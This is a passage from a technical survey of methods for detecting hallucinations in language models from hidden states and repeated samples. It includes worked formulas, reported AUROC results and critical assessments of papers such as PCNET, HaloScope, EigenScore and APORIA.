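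Lee and colleagues needed about 200 hidden-state coordinates, roughly 5% of the total, to recover nearly all of a probe's accuracy. Earlier work by Gao and others, which they discuss, found that changing fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons was enough to alter how much it hallucinates. Both findings can be true because many coordinates may reflect the state of a few influential ones.

Only an intervention can show whether a direction affects a model's answers. Lee and colleagues tested this on layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, using ten random directions as controls. Pushing hidden states along the mean shift made the model less truthful, and removing the shift made it more truthful. For that model and task, the direction has some influence on the answer as well as predicting the label.

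A detector can work without any such influence, as long as the signal it uses continues to accompany errors. Often it stops doing so when the questions change. Srey and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, using Ministral-8B. The average AUROC was 0.49 with hidden states as input, no better than guessing, and 0.61 with only the three dispersion and entropy measures.

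## Scoring how unusual a hidden state is

A probe learns from examples of right and wrong answers, so it may miss errors of a kind absent from its training data. In principle, anomaly detection needs only good examples. The detector learns where the hidden states of good outputs lie, then scores each new hidden state by how far it falls outside that region.

*Conversational Context Classification* (Pan, 2026) lists the main ways to describe the region that normal examples occupy. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal examples and treats everything outside it as an outlier. Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to the closest normal examples, and density methods measure how crowded the area around a point is. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal examples. It rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of its error can serve as the anomaly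 score. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) applies the general idea to language models, searching their activations for patterns that look unusual compared with a reference set with no anomalies.

### Distance and density

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

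$$d_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state of the good outputs and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which records how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula simply divides each deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation before computing the distance.

Suppose good outputs centre on the origin, with a standard deviation of 4 on the horizontal axis and 1 on the vertical axis. The points (4,0) and (0,4) are both 4 units from the origin, but their Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/1 = 4. A good output could easily land at (4,0) but would very rarely land at (0,4).

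Density gives the same ranking here. If the good outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the negative logarithm of the density at $h$ is

$$-\log p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_M(h)^2 + \text{constant}$$

In the example the constant is 3.22, so the two points score 3.72 and 11.22. This score, the negative log-likelihood, also works for distributions that are not Gaussian, which matters when good outputs form separate clusters. The average of two distant clusters lies in the empty space between them. A hidden state at that average would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero and look normal, but a density model that represents both clusters would give it a high anomaly score.

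Both approaches become difficult with thousands of coordinates, so detectors usually compress the hidden states first.

### PCNET

Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, built a density-based detector called PCNET. It works in four steps:

1. Take the last layer's hidden state at the last token.
2. Compress it with a two-layer neural network to a vector $z$ of 128 numbers.
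3. Compute a density $C(z)$ with a probabilistic circuit.
4. Use $S(z) = -\log C(z)$ as the score, and flag the output if the score passes a threshold chosen on validation data.

A probabilistic circuit is a network that builds a complicated density out of simple ones. At the bottom of the network, each of the 128 numbers has its own density, which in PCNET is a mixture of three bell-shaped curves. Product nodes multiply the densities of separate groups of numbers. Sum nodes take weighted averages of densities, which lets the circuit represent several clusters.

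In an example with a vector of two numbers and a circuit with two clusters, the densities in cluster A are 0.5 and 0.2, so their product is 0.1. In cluster B they are 0.01 and 0.3, so their product is 0.003. If A has a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4, the total density is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0612, and the score is 2.79. PCNET's circuit has about 1,000 nodes, and a single pass through them gives the exact result without sampling.

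The word "exact" describes only the arithmetic. PCNET raises the density of each number to a learned power between 0 and 1, so the result may not integrate to 1 as a probability density should. For example, a standard Gaussian curve raised to the power ½ encloses an area of about 2.24. Nielsen and colleagues call the circuit's output unnormalised. The lack of normalisation does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

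The compressing network and the circuit train together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[S(z^+)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \gamma + S(z^+) - S(z^-)\big)\big]$$

where $z^+$ comes from a factual example and $z^-$ from a hallucinated one, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 5$. The $\alpha$ term rewards high density for factual examples. The other term adds a penalty unless the hallucinated example scores at least 5 points higher, which corresponds to a density about 148 times lower. If the factual example scores 2 and the hallucinated one scores 4, the penalty is 3 and the loss is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. Once the hallucinated score reaches 7, the penalty disappears and the loss is 1.6.

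PCNET therefore trains on 250 labelled hallucinations and 250 factual examples. This makes it a supervised classifier whose output takes the form of a density, although the paper's title suggests anomaly detection from good examples alone. The hallucinated examples also stop the compressing network from reducing the loss by sending every hidden state, good or bad, to the same high-density point, which it could do with the $\alpha$ term alone.

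The table gives AUROC for the four models tested, averaged over three runs.

| Model | CoQA | SQuAD v2.0 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | PCNET average | HaloScope average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

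CoQA consists of conversational questions about a passage. PCNET had the highest average for every model, but TruthfulQA was much harder than the other datasets. The 0.66 for Llama-3.2-1B is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs.

The paper compares PCNET with token probabilities, a text-based judge called AutoFact, HaloScope, and a probe that predicts semantic entropy instead of correctness. None of these learned from the 500 labelled hidden states. The paper leaves out an important baseline, an ordinary logistic regression trained on those same examples, which would show whether modelling a density adds anything.

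The near-perfect scores on three of the datasets may be largely due to how the wrong answers were made, which the paper does not explain. The examples in its appendix include "PARIS" as the name of Henry VIII's second wife, "Jonathan Swift" as what people with thalassophobia fear, and "ROBERT SCHUMANN" as the county where the hill Brown Willy is located. These look like correct answers to other questions rather than a language model's mistakes. AutoFact's results support this reading. It judges only the text, and its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.80 for all four models, which would be unlikely if each model had written its own answers.

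A reply of the wrong type is much easier to spot than a plausible but wrong name. PCNET needed only 100 training examples to reach 0.97 to 0.99 on CoQA, which also suggests an easy task. Lee and colleagues found in their pilot with mean-shift directions that a detector trained on supplied text can drop to chance on answers the model generates itself. The PCNET results show that the method can separate matching from mismatched answers, but it is still unclear how well it detects a small model's own mistakes.

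### Learning from unlabelled answers

A company that runs a chatbot has many answers, but few are labelled as truthful or hallucinated. In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) train a detector on such unlabelled answers. They assume that most answers are truthful and that the hidden states of the hallucinated minority lie further from the centre along a few directions.

HaloScope first subtracts the average hidden state from each answer's hidden state, giving $f_i$. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions $v_j$ in which the answers vary most, with $\sigma_j$ measuring how much. Each answer gets the score

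$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,(f_i\cdot v_j)^2$$

Answers that score above a cutoff get the provisional label "hallucinated", and the rest get "truthful". A small neural network then trains on these labels. The network did better than the raw score on all four datasets.

This is close to the opposite of Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier example, the data vary most along the horizontal axis. Using only that direction and ignoring the constant $\sigma$, (4,0) scores 16 and (0,4) scores 0, so HaloScope rates (4,0) as more suspicious, although it is the ordinary point by Mahalanobis distance. Both scores can be reasonable because they are computed from different data. Mahalanobis distance is usually based on good outputs, whose variation is harmless, while HaloScope uses a mixture of good and bad outputs and depends on the bad ones causing much of the variation. If topic or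 phrasing causes more, HaloScope will find the wrong directions. This is a real possibility, since the mean-shift direction that Lee and colleagues studied accounted for less than 3% of the variance.

With Llama-2-7B-chat, HaloScope's AUROC was 0.79 on TruthfulQA, 0.77 on TriviaQA, 0.76 on CoQA and 0.94 on TyDiQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. A network trained on true labels reached 0.81 on TruthfulQA, only 0.02 higher than HaloScope with its guessed labels. The method still needs some labels to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cutoff, for which Du and colleagues used 100 validation examples.

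Other researchers have reported lower scores for HaloScope. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, tested it on OPT-6.7B with the same four datasets and got results 5 to 10 points below the original ones, although their scores for perplexity, a simpler baseline, were within 0.2 points of the originals. Nielsen and colleagues measured only 0.53 to 0.61 on TruthfulQA with newer models. HaloScope also did poorly in a controlled comparison discussed later.

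### Comparing two distances

The detector that Li, Zhang and colleagues propose, PALE, replaces human labels with artificial examples. They prompt a large commercial model, Claude, to write truthful and false answers to each question, and a filter keeps the best ones. The smaller model then reads these answers, and PALE fits one Gaussian to the hidden states of the truthful answers and another to those of the false ones, using five main directions. Its contrastive Mahalanobis score is the difference between two distances:

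$$\delta = d_M(z;\ \text{hallucinated}) - d_M(z;\ \text{truthful})$$

A hidden state at distance 1 from the truthful group and 4 from the hallucinated group scores 3, so a high score means the answer is probably truthful. The paper's explanation wrongly describes high scores as a sign of hallucination, so anyone implementing PALE should follow the formula instead.

On Qwen2.5-7B, PALE scored between 0.73 and 0.84 and beat all 11 baselines on all four datasets. Its results on a Llama model were less consistent. On CoQA it scored 0.58, while lexical similarity, which just compares the wording of several sampled answers, scored 0.74.

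Learning from truthful examples alone was useful, but in one of the paper's ablations on TruthfulQA, adding untruthful examples raised AUROC by an average of 11.7%.

### Distance from the next-best token

Image classifiers have a problem similar to hallucination. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will still label a photo of a car as one or the other. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising such inputs. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) drew the parallel with hallucination. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapted two existing detection methods, NCI and fDBD, to language models.

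They treat the choice of the next token as a classification. The model has a weight vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and it scores the token by multiplying $w_v$ with the last hidden state $z$. (Some models also add a constant, omitted here.) If $\hat c$ is the highest-scoring token, the two measures are

$$s_{\text{NCI}} = \frac{w_{\hat c}\cdot(z-\mu)}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert}, \qquad s_{\text{fDBD}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c}\frac{\lvert (w_{\hat c}-w_c)\cdot z\rvert}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert\,\lVert z-\mu\rVert}$$

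NCI measures how closely the hidden state points towards the weight vector of the highest-scoring token. fDBD measures how far the hidden state would have to move before another token scored higher, averaged over the $k$ strongest alternatives. The detector averages each measure over all the tokens in the answer, and low values suggest hallucination.

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with weight vectors (1,0) and (0,1), and $\mu$ is zero. A hidden state of (3,1) gives token scores of 3 and 1, an NCI of 0.95 and an fDBD of 0.45. At (2.1, 1.9), the first token still has the higher score, but only by 0.2, and NCI falls to 0.74 and fDBD to 0.05.

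In the original methods, $\mu$ is the average hidden state over the training data, which is impractical to compute for a language model. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point at which the model scores all tokens as equally as possible. For Llama-3.2-3B, that point is the origin. When they instead used the average hidden state over the training questions of CSQA, a common-sense test, NCI's AUROC fell from 0.661 to 0.628.

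Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which compares an output with known good outputs, these measures reflect how decisively the hidden state favours one token. This is closely related to the token's probability, so they are likely to miss confident errors, as token probabilities do.

However, the measures need no detector training and only one answer, and they add less than 1 millisecond to the 32 milliseconds that Llama-3.2-3B takes per token. On CSQA and two sets of mathematics problems, fDBD scored 0.69 to 0.76 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.72 to 0.78 with Qwen2.5-7B. This was 3 to 11 points above perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. These figures use a value of $k$ tuned on labelled examples, but including the whole vocabulary instead lowers the scores by only about 1 point. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-3B, both measures reached 0.68, compared with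 0.64 for perplexity. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

### Dependence between question and answer

*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) presents HIDE, a method that compares an answer's hidden states with the question's. The theory is that the answer's states depend strongly on the question's when the answer is sound, and less so when the model hallucinates. *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (2025) takes a related approach, measuring how far the answer's hidden states deviate from the prompt's.

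HIDE selects up to 20 keyword tokens from the question and the same number from the answer, and takes their hidden states at the middle layer. For every two question tokens, and for every two answer tokens, it calculates a similarity:

$$k(u,v) = e^{-\gamma\lVert u-v\rVert^2}$$

This produces two tables, $A$ for the question and $B$ for the answer, with the diagonals set to zero. The score is an adapted version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a standard measure of statistical dependence:

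$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\operatorname{tr}(AB) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^{\top}A\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^{\top}B\mathbf{1})}{n^2} - \frac{2}{n}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}AB\,\mathbf{1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens selected from each side and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. A low score suggests hallucination.

With four Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, HIDE's AUROC was 0.75 to 0.80 on SQuAD and Natural Questions. On TriviaQA it was 0.58 to 0.66, well below the 0.77 to 0.81 for lexical similarity. One reason is that many TriviaQA answers are very short. If an answer is a single token, such as "Greece", its HIDE score is zero whether it is right or wrong.

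The formula suggests a deeper problem. If all the similarities are close to 1, it reduces to

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

which depends only on how many tokens HIDE selected. The score would then be 0 for one token, 0.25 for two, 0.12 for seven and 0.05 for twenty.

HIDE may mostly reflect the length of the answer, flagging single tokens and answers with more than about seven keywords. Several of the paper's results fit this pattern. The scores range from 0 to 0.25, and the best cutoff averages 0.12. The choice of layer makes almost no difference. The standard form of the criterion, which removes whatever all the similarities have in common, never rose above 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for Llama-3-8B, so there was hardly any variation left to measure. The tests compare answers with short reference answers, so long ones would often count as wrong anyway. None of the paper's five ablations checks length alone.

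The criterion also requires matched pairs of observations, such as the height and weight of the same person. HIDE chooses its question keywords and answer keywords independently, so there is no natural reason to match the third keyword in one list with the third in the other.

### Thresholds with a limit on false alarms

Each of these scores needs a cutoff. Conformal detection chooses one in a way that limits false alarms, whatever the score. It requires a calibration set of $n$ normal examples that played no part in building the detector. If their anomaly scores are $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and a new input scores $a$, its p-value is

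$$p = \frac{\#\{i : a_i \ge a\} + 1}{n+1}$$

Suppose 3 of 99 calibration examples score at least as high as the new input. Then $p = 4/100 = 0.04$, and a detector with a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ flags the input. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its rank among them is random, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee does not cover missed anomalies, and it holds even if the score cannot distinguish anomalies from normal inputs.

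In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) apply this to models specialised in one field of medicine. Their score assumes that a model's answers are more robust on familiar questions. They switch off the most active neurons in a layer, five at a time up to 30, and rerun the model each time until a judge model classifies the answer as changed. The fewer neurons this takes, the more unusual the question is scored. They do this separately in layers 7, 15 and 22, then combine the three p-values by doubling their average, which preserves the guarantee. P-values of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.10 combine to 0.14, so an input that looks unusual in one layer may still not be flagged.

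The inputs to detect were questions about COVID-19 and general medical exam questions. The AUROC was 0.83 and 0.91 for EYE-LLaMA, an eye-care model, and 0.95 and 0.96 for the 7-billion-parameter MentaLLaMA, a mental-health model. False alarms stayed within the limit for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at higher values of $\varepsilon$. Gupta and colleagues attribute the excess to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well enough.

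In the paper, the AUROC for layer 7 of EYE-LLaMA on the COVID-19 questions was 0.53 with the raw score and 0.77 with the p-value. This gap is puzzling because the p-value only converts the score to a rank, so the two AUROCs should be nearly equal. The two versions may have differed in how they handled questions whose answer never changed.

The method flags unfamiliar questions rather than false answers. The labels record which dataset a question came from, so flagging a COVID-19 question counts as correct even if EYE-LLaMA answers it correctly. The detector would probably miss a wrong answer to a routine question about eyes. Limiting false alarms about hallucinations would require a calibration set of answers known to be correct. The detector would then flag, on average, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new correct answers from the same distribution.

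### False answers that look typical

Anomaly detection may miss common misconceptions because it assumes that false outputs are unusual. For example, many people believe that antibiotics cure viral infections, and a model trained on many texts that repeat this claim may produce it as readily as a fact. The resulting sentence is fluent, its topic is familiar, and the model may assign each token a high probability, so a detector trained only on good outputs is unlikely to flag it.

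TruthfulQA tests this directly, because its questions target such misconceptions.

| Method | What it learns from | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCNET | Labelled right and wrong answers | 0.66 to 0.81 |
| PALE | Right and wrong answers written by another model | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| HaloScope | Unlabelled answers, plus 100 validation examples | 0.53 to 0.82 across three papers |
| NCI and fDBD | No training examples | 0.68 |

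HaloScope's 0.82 comes from a model with 13 billion parameters, and its best result on a smaller model is 0.79. The models and labelling methods differ, so the scores in the table can't be used to rank the detectors. But all of them are well below the 0.91 to 0.98 that PCNET achieved on its other datasets. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to misconceptions that the models learned in training. Much of the gap could also be because the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are plausible replies to the question, unlike "PARIS" for the name of a queen.

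Cheang and colleagues' findings, described earlier, are stronger evidence because they come from the models' own errors. Detectors did much worse on wrong answers that drew on what the model had stored about the subject than on wrong answers that were closer to blind guesses.

Labelled examples can help detect misconceptions. When Qwen3-4B answered a question about viral infections with "You should take antibiotics", PCNET scored the answer 7.41. A corrected answer recommending rest and fluids scored −2.31. But PCNET was trained on labelled falsehoods, and having to collect those in advance gives up the main advantage of anomaly detection, which is that it should work on errors nobody has anticipated.

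A detector can also make the opposite mistake and flag a true answer because it looks unusual. The stored answer to a question about the county town of Mayo is "CASTLE BAR", which is correct apart from its spelling. PCNET accepted it with Llama-3.1-8B but flagged it with Mistral-7B.

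## Comparing several answers to the same question

Most of the detectors described so far assess an answer from a single run of the model. Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers differ. This approach relies on self-consistency, the idea that answers should agree across runs if the model has learned the relevant fact and differ otherwise.

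Two answers can agree without sharing any words, so a detector needs a way to compare meanings. Semantic entropy does this by grouping. As *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the score in its simplest form is

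$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Ten answers that all mean "Paris" score 0. Eight that mean "Paris" and two that mean "Lyon" score 0.50, and ten answers split evenly among five meanings score 1.61. A separate model usually judges entailment, so a phone or laptop would have to run two models.

### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compare the answers' hidden states instead, which removes the need for a second model. Their detector samples $K$ answers (ten in the main experiments) and takes the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. These vectors, each with $d$ coordinates, form the columns of a matrix $Z$, and the covariance matrix is

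$$\Sigma = Z^{\top} J Z, \qquad J = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

$\Sigma$ has one row and one column per answer, and each entry measures how similar two answers are. Its eigenvalues measure how much the answers vary along independent directions. EigenScore is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

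The two forms are equal because a matrix's determinant is the product of its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ includes a small constant, $\alpha = 0.001$, which keeps the determinant above zero, as in SIVR. For Gaussian data, the log-determinant of the covariance gives the entropy up to constants, so EigenScore is a rough counterpart of semantic entropy for hidden states.

Suppose there are two eigenvalues. If both are 0.01, the score is $(\ln 0.01 + \ln 0.01)/2 \approx -4.6$, which indicates that the answers agree closely. If they are 1 and 0.5, the score is $(\ln 1 + \ln 0.5)/2 \approx -0.35$, which indicates that the answers vary more and the risk of hallucination is higher.

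Real scores differ slightly because $J$ subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates, not the average answer. What the answers share stays in the matrix, so one eigenvalue remains large even when all the answers are identical. In one published case, LLaMA-7B gave the same answer ten times. The largest eigenvalue was 5.23, the other nine were 0.001, and the score was −2.63. (That score fits base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms would give −6.05 without changing the ranking of answers.) When asked where the body best absorbs iron, the model gave answers that included the liver, the small intestine and fatty tissue, and the score rose to −1.40, above the cutoff of −1.74.

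Comparing hidden states can also reveal agreement between answers that are worded differently. When the model was asked which country the United States won its independence from, it answered "britain", "england" and "great britain". The EigenScore was −2.23, so the detector accepted the answer, while lexical similarity wrongly flagged it.

On LLaMA-7B, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA, 0.82 on SQuAD and 0.77 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.75, 0.75 and 0.74 for lexical similarity. On TriviaQA, it reached 0.83, slightly below the 0.84 for perplexity, which needs only one answer. The EigenScore figures include a small gain from clipping extreme hidden-state values.

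Later tests were less favourable. Chen, Liu and colleagues labelled answers by their similarity to a reference answer, in some cases with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE labels with GPT-4o-mini's judgements, which agreed with human annotators much better than the ROUGE labels did. The table gives the average AUROC over three question sets.

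| Model and detector | ROUGE labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B: EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Mistral-7B: EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Mistral-7B: semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |

Answer length probably explains much of the drop. A long correct answer shares only a small part of its words with a short reference, so ROUGE tends to label it as a hallucination. EigenScore also rises with length, with a correlation of 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of the ten samples gave an AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral, close to EigenScore's 0.75 and 0.69.

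### APORIA

Ricco and colleagues studied repeated answers on a much larger scale. Their method, APORIA (ICML 2026), examines how the answers to one question are positioned relative to each other in latent space, then uses a few labelled answers to label the rest.

The SOCRATES-300K dataset starts from 100 question templates about recurring events, such as "Who won the Giro d'Italia overall in [year]?" Filling in 2020 and 2022 gives 200 prompts. Each of ten base models (models without training to follow instructions) with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered every prompt 150 times, producing 300,000 answers. Some questions have no winner because Wimbledon and the Eurovision Song Contest did not take place in 2020.

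A sentence encoder turns each answer into 384 numbers. For each prompt, APORIA measures the distances between pairs of correct answers, between pairs of hallucinated answers, and between mixed pairs. Correct answers tend to cluster more tightly than hallucinated ones. The gap between the two within-class distance distributions averaged 1.02, compared with 0.34 when the labels were randomly shuffled. But the classes overlap heavily, and the distance between a correct and a hallucinated answer averaged only 1.13 times the distance within a class. On prompts where most answers were hallucinated, four of the ten models showed no significant difference in clustering.

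To separate the classes, APORIA projects the answers onto a single line, the Fisher direction:

$$v \propto (S_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_G - \mu_H)$$

Here $\mu_G$ and $\mu_H$ are the averages of the correct ("genuine") and hallucinated answers, $S_W$ describes the variation within the classes, and $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate. This is the same idea as the linear discriminant analysis described earlier. On this line, the ratio of between-class to within-class distances rises from 1.13 to 7.26. That probably overstates the separation, because with 150 points and 384 coordinates, some line will separate almost any labelling. The shuffling test doesn't rule this out, since it covers only the original distances. Predictions for answers not used to choose the line are better evidence.

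APORIA-LP (label propagation) makes such predictions by placing a new answer on the line and comparing its distances to the labelled answers in each class with the distances between those labelled answers. It assigns the new answer to the class where the two sets of distances are more similar. Suppose two correct answers lie at 0 and 1, two hallucinated ones at 5 and 9, and the new answer at 6. The new answer is 6 and 5 away from the correct answers, which are 1 apart, so its distances differ from theirs by 4.5 on average. It is 1 and 3 away from the hallucinated answers, which are 4 apart, so the average difference is 2. APORIA-LP therefore labels the new answer "hallucinated".

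When two thirds of the answers to each prompt were used as labelled examples, the average F1 on the remaining third was 90.7%. According to the abstract, as few as 30 to 50 labels are enough for an F1 above 90%, but in the detailed results F1 was 87.9% with 30 labels and 89.7% with 50, and did not exceed 90% until there were 75.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because 80.9% of the answers were hallucinated. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 89%, which is higher than APORIA-LP's score with 30 labels. Accuracy gives a clearer comparison:

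| Model | Flagging every answer | APORIA-LP with two thirds labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.4% | 89.1% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 66.4% | 85.2% |
| Average of all ten models | 80.9% | 87.2% |

The method learns something for most models, but its unusual way of comparing distances is unnecessary. In a comparison on the same line, ordinary linear regression was slightly more accurate (88.3% against 87.0%).

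A more basic limitation is that the direction changes with the question. For the same model, the average cosine similarity between directions from different prompts was 0.06, so every new question needs its own labels. To label 30 answers to "Who won the Giro d'Italia overall in 2020?", a person has to know who won. APORIA-LP is therefore useful for labelling large research datasets with less manual work, but not for warning a user about one answer.

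The results also provide little evidence about latent features in the sense used here. The 384 numbers come from the encoder, so the tighter clustering is a property of the answers' meanings, and the models' own hidden states may not cluster in the same way.

Ricco and colleagues kept only prompts with at least five correct and five hallucinated answers, which excluded 22% of the model-prompt combinations. They argue that the model must know the answer in these cases, so its errors are failures to retrieve knowledge. But five correct answers out of 150 are weak evidence of knowledge. For example, one question asks which country won the Six Nations rugby championship, and guessing randomly among the six teams would produce about 25 correct answers.

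Claude's labels add further uncertainty because nearly all their errors were rejections of answers that people accepted. The labels matched the human consensus on 87.9% of 1,000 checked answers. In 117 of the 121 disagreements, Claude rejected an answer that people accepted, most often because it included correct details that nobody had asked for. Of the 1,000 answers, 157 were labelled "correct". If Claude assigned those labels, people accepted 270 answers and Claude rejected 43% of them.

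In a second experiment, with 199 CoQA questions and three models of 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, APORIA-LP's F1 rose to 97%. But the labels came from ROUGE, which made the task easier because answers with similar wording tended to get both the same label and similar encoder vectors.

### Following the spectrum within one answer

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, called its spectrum, can also describe variation within a single answer. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) tracks this spectrum as the model writes, so it does not need repeated sampling.

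At each token, EigenTrack joins the hidden states from several layers into one long vector. It stacks the vectors of the most recent tokens and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance. It then derives 22 features from the eigenvalues, including the largest values, the gaps between them and their entropy. Other features measure how far the eigenvalues are from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, the spectrum that random noise would produce. The theory is that hidden states lose structure during a hallucination and come to resemble noise. A small recurrent network processes the features in order and learns from labelled examples to distinguish hallucinated answers from factual ones.

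| Model | EigenTrack | HaloScope | INSIDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMa 1B | 0.842 | 0.820 | 0.753 |
| LLaMa 3B | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| LLaMa 7B | 0.894 | 0.861 | 0.810 |

These AUROC values come from passages in the HaluEval benchmark. EigenTrack also scored 0.824 on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters and 0.931 on one with 7 billion. An unknown part of EigenTrack's lead over HaloScope and INSIDE comes from training on labels, which those two methods do not use.

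The way the researchers built the hallucinated class is a bigger concern. For each passage, the model's answer to the real question counted as factual, and its answer to an unrelated question written by another model counted as hallucinated. A detector could therefore succeed by detecting that the question does not fit the passage, without detecting any fabrication. AUROC starts near 0.5 and climbs steeply within the first few tokens. Ettori and colleagues interpret this as an early warning of hallucination, but a mismatched question could produce the same pattern. A fairer test would use right and wrong answers to the same question.

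### Errors that repeat in every sample

Repeated sampling cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. When Chen, Liu and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B who had won the most Stanley Cups, it answered "the detroit red wings" ten times, but the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The EigenScore was −2.63, the same as for a question that the model answered correctly ten times.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common and serious self-consistent errors are. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply with model size. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they make up a larger share of larger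 models' errors.

They then tested detectors separately on the two kinds of error. The table gives AUROC on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B: repeated errors | Llama-3.1-8B: varying errors | Qwen2.5-7B: repeated errors | Qwen2.5-7B: varying errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
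| Probe on hidden states | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition. These errors have close to the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers vary, so the correct answers often look more suspicious. The probe's result is more informative because the sorting rule did not use hidden states. The probe also did worse on repeated errors, even though it had trained on such errors, but it stayed well above chance. Hidden states therefore contain some information about these errors that the spread between answers does not.

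The last row of the table adds a probe on the hidden states of a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, as it reads the answer. This works because models tend to make different repeated errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same repeated error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. The second model can be small. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination did not use the original model's hidden states.

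APORIA's filter excludes questions that a model always gets wrong, so its results are a poor guide to how well clustering would work on misconceptions. EigenTrack does not depend on disagreement between answers, but Ettori and colleagues did not test it separately on repeated errors.

### The cost of sampling

Generating the extra answers takes far longer than comparing them. Once the answers were generated, Chen, Liu and colleagues needed only 0.06 seconds for clipping and EigenScore on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Accuracy improved up to about 15 answers and then levelled off.

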